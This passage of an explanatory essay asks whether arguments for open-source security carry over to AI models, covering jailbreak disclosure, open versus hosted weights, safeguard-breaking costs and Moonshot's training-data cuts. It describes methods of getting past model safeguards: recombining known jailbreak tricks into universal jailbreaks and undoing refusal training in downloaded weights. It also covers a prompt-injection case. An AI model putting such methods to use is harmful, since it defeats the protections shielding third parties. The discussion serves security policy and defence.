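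Volunteers who publish code without selling it have no such duties. The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help to develop, but they don't face fines.

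Varian concluded that the cost of failure should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. In the earlier example, a bank with $100,000 at stake did all the checking, although an expert on the library could have done it at a quarter of the cost. The bank spent about $7,800 and left a 2% chance of failure. If the expert had to cover the bank's losses as well, the expert would do the checking, spend about $2,700 and leave a 0.5% chance.

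Varian's rule works badly if the expert is an unpaid maintainer, who could face a $100,000 claim and would be wise to stop publishing the library. The Act instead puts the cost on companies that earn money from the code. They can still get the cheaper result by hiring the expert.

The manufacturer can often install fixes with the least effort. In 2026 an American power company found an old copy of curl's library on its computers and asked Stenberg to update it. He couldn't, because another application had installed that copy and only the application's manufacturer knew how to replace it safely. If the application were sold in the EU, its manufacturer would have to provide that update to customers from December 2027.

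The Act doesn't abolish free riding. Suppose it raised the stake of each of a thousand companies that use Picload from $10,000 to $100,000. In Varian's model, the chance of failure would fall from 10% to 1%, but one company would still do all the checking while the other 999 waited. Companies may also meet the duty to take care by sending volunteers questionnaires, which would take up time the volunteers need for repairs.

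In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists raised a different objection to the reporting rule. They warned that governments would be collecting details of unfixed vulnerabilities, which spies could steal or misuse. The final text lets the authorities hold back a warning from their counterparts in other EU countries in exceptional cases, but the manufacturer must still send the authorities a first warning within a day, usually before a fix exists.

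## Do the arguments hold for AI models?

An AI product consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it, which runs the servers, keeps customers' accounts apart and, in an agent, carries out the commands that the model writes. The arguments about open code apply to this software unchanged. If a chatbot uses Picload to open pictures that customers send, the missing check is as dangerous as it is on the print shop's website, and the same one-line change fixes it.

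Unlike source code, a trained model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and no programmer can point to the one that is wrong. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they run, which concentrate on problems such as stolen company data and faulty logins, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

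Developers offer models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter a copy. Publishing weights reveals less than publishing source code. Weights are more like a compiled program, because people can run and change them but can't easily tell from them why the model behaves as it does. The closest equivalent of source code would include the training data, which developers often can't publish because some of it is private.

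### Why openness might help

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them, as with open-source software. A year later he wrote that Meta might have to be careful about what it published because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a system can make its flaws harder to find. They object to relying on secrecy because the flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes the design, and because secrecy discourages people who would have reported them. They think AI companies are repeating the early history of software security, when vendors threatened researchers, whom they later began to pay. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or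 discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings.

Hall and colleagues ask developers, among other things, for a complete statement of what a system does not protect against, so that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the developer claims to have covered it. They don't want developers to publish every detail, and the developer of a hosted model could write such a statement without releasing any weights. Park and Park also define openness broadly in their game between good and bad hats. A promise not to sue honest researchers, or an offer to pay them, makes searching less burdensome and so counts towards openness. By that definition, a hosted model with a friendly reporting programme is more open than one whose owner threatens testers.

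Defenders of open weights add that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could already do. If criminals succeed in 10% of their attempts with existing models and would succeed in 12% with a new one, the release is responsible for two percentage points.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. A company can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone, and can adapt it to a particular job. Researchers can use it to study AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists these benefits in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, argues that open weights also let more organisations check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

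The marginal test can miss the combined effect of many developers' releases. If ten developers in turn each raise the criminals' success rate by two percentage points, the rate rises from 10% to 30%, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little.

### Why models might be different

The main objection is that when a tester finds a new jailbreak in a published model, the developer cannot fix the copies that other people hold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that anyone with the weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests, and can switch off any monitoring that came with it.

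Hall and colleagues report a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI models than software security, mainly because flaws are hard to fix in both AI and biology. A software company can change its program within days of a report, but nobody can change human bodies that quickly when a researcher describes a new way to make a virus more dangerous, so biologists have more reason to keep quiet.

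Security researchers have long defended encrypted messaging, even though criminals use it, because it also protects dissidents and journalists. Hall and colleagues think some of that reasoning may carry over to AI, but they see only limited parallels between the misuse of AI and these older arguments about privacy tools. The comparison seems weakest for the most capable models, since encryption hides a criminal's plan while a model may help carry it out.

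One of their own examples supports both sides. Around 2000, companies and public bodies released data about people's reading, viewing and health after removing the names. Researchers showed that they could still identify many of the people, and organisations became more careful about what they released. Open research had corrected the mistaken belief that removing names was enough to hide people's identities, but nobody could withdraw the data already released.

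The argument for open code relies on several conditions, which hold to different degrees for the two kinds of model:

| Condition | Open-source code | Open-weight model | Hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders inspect it? | Yes, line by line | They can run and alter it, but seldom see the training data | They can send it requests |
| May they test it? | Usually | Usually, on their own machines | Terms of service often forbid it |
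| Does somebody receive reports? | The maintainer | The developer, who can fix only later versions | Few developers have a suitable channel |
| Can somebody repair a flaw cleanly? | Usually | Only by training a new version | Often by adding a filter, which may block honest users |
| Does the repair reach every copy? | When users install it | Only where the owner wants it | Yes, at once |
| Is the user the victim? | Usually | Sometimes the user is the attacker | Sometimes the user is the attacker |

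### Who can look, and who may

Outsiders can find many jailbreaks without the weights by sending requests and reading the answers, just as a fuzzer can crash a program without the source code. With the weights, researchers can also study what happens inside the model, repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, and test without fear of losing their account.

Attackers can also probe the safeguards of a downloaded model without being seen, whereas the developer of a hosted model can monitor requests and block customers who keep probing. Attackers can test open-source software in private too, but a vulnerability they find disappears from machines whose owners install the fix.

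Legal risk falls mainly on people who test hosted models. Asking a model for dangerous output breaks most developers' usage policies, even if the tester only wants to report the result. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules of a reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this protection may not cover jailbreaks, because the programmes often exclude them. By Park and Park's reasoning, the legal risk should discourage honest testers more than criminals.

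### Whether finders report what they find

In the game, a good hat reports every find and the owner then repairs it. With AI models, this often doesn't happen. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred participants from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it had fixed them. Neither company published its rules for grading reports.

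This is stricter than the embargo on a software vulnerability, which normally ends when the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. It could also keep other developers from learning about a flaw in their own models, because the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn them.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the developer now called SpaceXAI, using the email address the company gave for such problems. The report included evidence of severely dangerous answers, but the only reply was automatic. One explanation is that safety teams are short of staff. Another is that companies fear lawsuits, because a written record that they knew of a danger could help prove negligence.

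In 2026 Anthropic also set up a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that make its model Claude Fable 5 assist cyberattacks. Anybody can report without signing an agreement, tell other developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic created the channel because of outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its hacking abilities.

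Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and so has an interest in more outside testing. But the terms of the programmes are easy to check, and the two companies' agreements restrict more than a software embargo does.

### Repairing a flaw without breaking something else

The Picload fix has no side effects because a single number separates attacks from honest use. Many requests to an AI model can't be separated this way, because a maintainer who asks how an attacker could exploit a flaw may use the same words as an attacker.

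A developer can retrain the model to refuse malicious requests or put a filter in front of it. A filter is quick to change, but it can block many honest requests. Suppose a hosted model receives a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and a new filter blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the others. It blocks 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 honest ones. AISI notes that categories of misuse with fewer innocent purposes may be easier to defend against for this reason. Help with software vulnerabilities has many innocent purposes, so it is among the harder categories.

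Developers disagree about how hard it is to fix jailbreaks. Google has said that it takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on buttons in its products for reporting bad answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Both can be right if companies can block a known technique quickly but need longer to make the model itself reliable.

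The number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of how much work remains. Suppose an attacker has 20 basic tricks and each attack combines three of them, giving 1,140 possible attacks. A defence that reliably stops one trick removes 171 of them, and one that stops ten tricks leaves only 120. Defenders can therefore make progress by removing tricks, even if they could never block every attack separately, much as a memory-safe language prevents many vulnerabilities at once. Real defences will do worse if tricks they stop individually still work in combination.

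Hall and colleagues identify a problem for transparency that they don't find in ordinary security. Developers train and filter AI systems by optimising a score, such as a measure of how harmful an answer looks. Once people know how the score works, they can write requests or answers that score well but are still harmful. Kerckhoffs's rule lets a designer publish everything except the key, but a filter that relies on recognising bad requests has no key to keep secret.

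### Copies that nobody can recall

In the race formula, the chance that users stay safe throughout is at most e^(−AL), however many defenders search. For an AI model, L is the time until every copy has the repair. A repair to a hosted model protects all its users as soon as the developer makes it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but people can keep using their old copies, and for those copies L has no limit.

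The table shows the ceiling for two values of A from the earlier examples.

| Time until every copy has the repair | Ceiling if A is 0.001 a day | Ceiling if A is 0.025 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| 30 days | 97% | 47% |
| 1 year | 69% | 0.01% |
| 5 years | 16% | Practically zero |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

Park and Park's result doesn't apply to these copies either. If a good hat finds a flaw in published weights, a bad hat can still find it there.

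A developer can also take a hosted model out of service, as happened with Claude Fable 5, but no government could have done that to a model file stored on thousands of private computers.

L is endless only when the owner of a copy doesn't want the repair. Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to sort its mail and learns that the model will obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a letter. The flaw puts the hospital itself at risk, so it wants the corrected version as much as the print shop wants the new Picload. Outsiders who find and report the flaw protect the hospital, and L is the time the hospital takes to switch to the new version. For this kind of flaw, the arguments for open code apply fairly well to open weights.

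Misuse is different because the person running the model is the attacker. Somebody who wants help with a crime will keep using the version that gives it. The victims may never have used the model, and they have no update to install. Other people can be harmed when a model reveals private text that it memorised in training. Hall and colleagues ask who should hear about such a flaw first: the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes. The developer may want to keep the flaw quiet, while the people described may want to know at once.

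Software sometimes has this problem as well. Criminals use the tools that security researchers publish for testing networks. But most of the evidence about open code concerns programs whose users want protection, so we can learn little from it about models whose users want the safeguards removed.

### How hard the safeguards are to break

AISI's experts measure a safeguard by how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. They compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. They broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times as much effort. Several companies had added layers of safeguards by then, so the easy flaws were probably disappearing. But AISI compared only two systems, and it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

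Protecting a model against one danger doesn't protect it against others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The company had invested in defending against the biological ones.

More capable models are not reliably safer. AISI used data from its Agent Security Challenge, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave, to compare each model's general ability with its resistance to attack. Differences in ability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

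FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four hosted models under identical conditions in July 2026. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, wrote a program to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. An attacker using this program would spend about $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that was universal in every field, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

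These prices are probably too low for a beginner, who would first have to build the program, and too high for an expert, who would learn from each attempt. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model that passes these tests may still have such a flaw.

Every weakness that FAR.AI found was of a known type that other developers already defended against, so the same flaws recur across companies. When OpenSSL's maintainers fixed Heartbleed, their repair could go into every product that used the library. AI developers don't share safeguards this way, so each has to repair its own model. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard of defences that some developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it of the models they buy.

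Uneven safeguards matter because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. If two models are equally useful for a crime, the $14,000 cost of breaking one gives little protection when the other costs $24 to break. Misuse is therefore partly a weakest-link problem, though the model with weaker safeguards may also give poorer help.

Safeguards on the best hosted models can delay attackers only until open-weight models catch up. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The delay can therefore last several months, the kind of head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders.

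### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer repair every copy. In October 2026, before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion weights, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and exercises. It did this to reduce the model's hacking ability while trying to keep its general programming skill.

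Leaving material out of the training data differs from training a model to refuse, which leaves the ability in place and which anybody with the weights can easily undo. A model that never saw the material doesn't have the ability, though a determined owner could probably train it further on public texts about hacking. AISI had reported early evidence that this method can stop a model from learning harmful skills while keeping useful ones, but thought it unclear how precise the method would be in practice.

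Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of how well a model exploits real software flaws. The scores in the first column come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of tasks solved | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
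| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks. If the test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Moonshot made a form of the marginal-risk argument when it said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. On Moonshot's test, the released version scored below DeepSeek's model, which people could already use. The version without the cuts would have scored above DeepSeek's model.

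In an independent test reported in December, AISI found that the published Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on three simulated corporate networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and AISI did not need to alter it first. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

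So the release probably raised what anyone can do with open weights. AISI didn't test the version without the cuts, which might have done better still. The most likely reason for the small effect is that attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and a developer that wants to sell a strong programming model can't remove those skills.

Safety may not have been Moonshot's only motive. A week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI technology, including a ban on exporting tools that generate malicious software and restrictions on tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. The British and American governments were also paying attention, and had tested Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, in July, before its weights were due to be released.

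*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes that test, which AISI ran with CAISI, its American counterpart. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on 20 of the flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

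The network in that test had no active defenders, so we can't tell from the results how Kimi K3 would do against a well-guarded company. But the test shows that outsiders can measure a model's dangerous abilities before anyone can download it, if the developer gives them enough time.

### Who pays for the testing

Developers pay for most of the work on their own safeguards, through staff, contractors and bounties. Governments fund AISI and CAISI. Non-profits such as FAR.AI test models for developers and publish comparisons. Unpaid researchers also do some of the work.

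Free riding should be worse with AI models than with shared code. In Varian's model, the bank pays to have Picload checked because it has the most to lose. No customer has the same reason to pay for safeguards against misuse, since the losses fall on strangers. That leaves the developer to pay, and how much it has to lose depends on reputation, regulation and the chance of being sued.

With the numbers from the Picload example, where a unit of checking costs $1,000, a developer that expects to lose $10,000 from a serious misuse of its model stops checking when the chance of failure falls to 10%. If strangers would lose another $990,000 and the developer had to cover that too, it would keep checking until the chance fell to 0.1%.

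Liability could therefore bring in more testing, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid learning about flaws. A developer that expects a lawsuit may prefer not to answer a report. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty addresses a similar problem in software by penalizing companies that fail to report.

Developers also gain from one another's testing, because many jailbreaks work on several models. Each would like the others to find and share them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement to share such information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it more and to publish how much they do.

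### Proposals for reporting flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers keep reporting channels open all year, cover every kind of serious harm, publish the standard by which they grade reports, and have an outside expert hear appeals. Under their proposal, agreements with testers would still keep dangerous outputs and full prompts secret, but would let testers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period.

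In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. It would grade each report, tell every affected developer at the same time under a limited embargo, and pay finders from a fund that the developers share. It would also publish how many flaws each model had and how long the repairs took, giving hosted models the kind of response-time figures that already exist for software.

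Parts of this have begun. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. Anthropic has published a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

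Above all, Hall and colleagues emphasise protecting researchers who report in good faith. A safe harbour that explicitly covered jailbreaks would have little downside for a developer, since criminals break the terms of service anyway. Developers would still need to tell honest testers from attackers who claim to be testing. They could ask testers to register and stay within agreed limits, as many software bounty programmes do.

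These proposals suit hosted models best. An embargo on a jailbreak can end when the developer changes the hosted model, but for weights that people have already downloaded, no fix will arrive to end the embargo. Publishing the flaw would help honest owners of those copies, who could add their own filters, but it would help attackers just as much.

Reports on open-weight models are therefore most useful before the developer publishes the weights, when it can still retrain the model or decide not to release it. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model, and K3.1 Pro's within 12. The two governments released their findings on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due.
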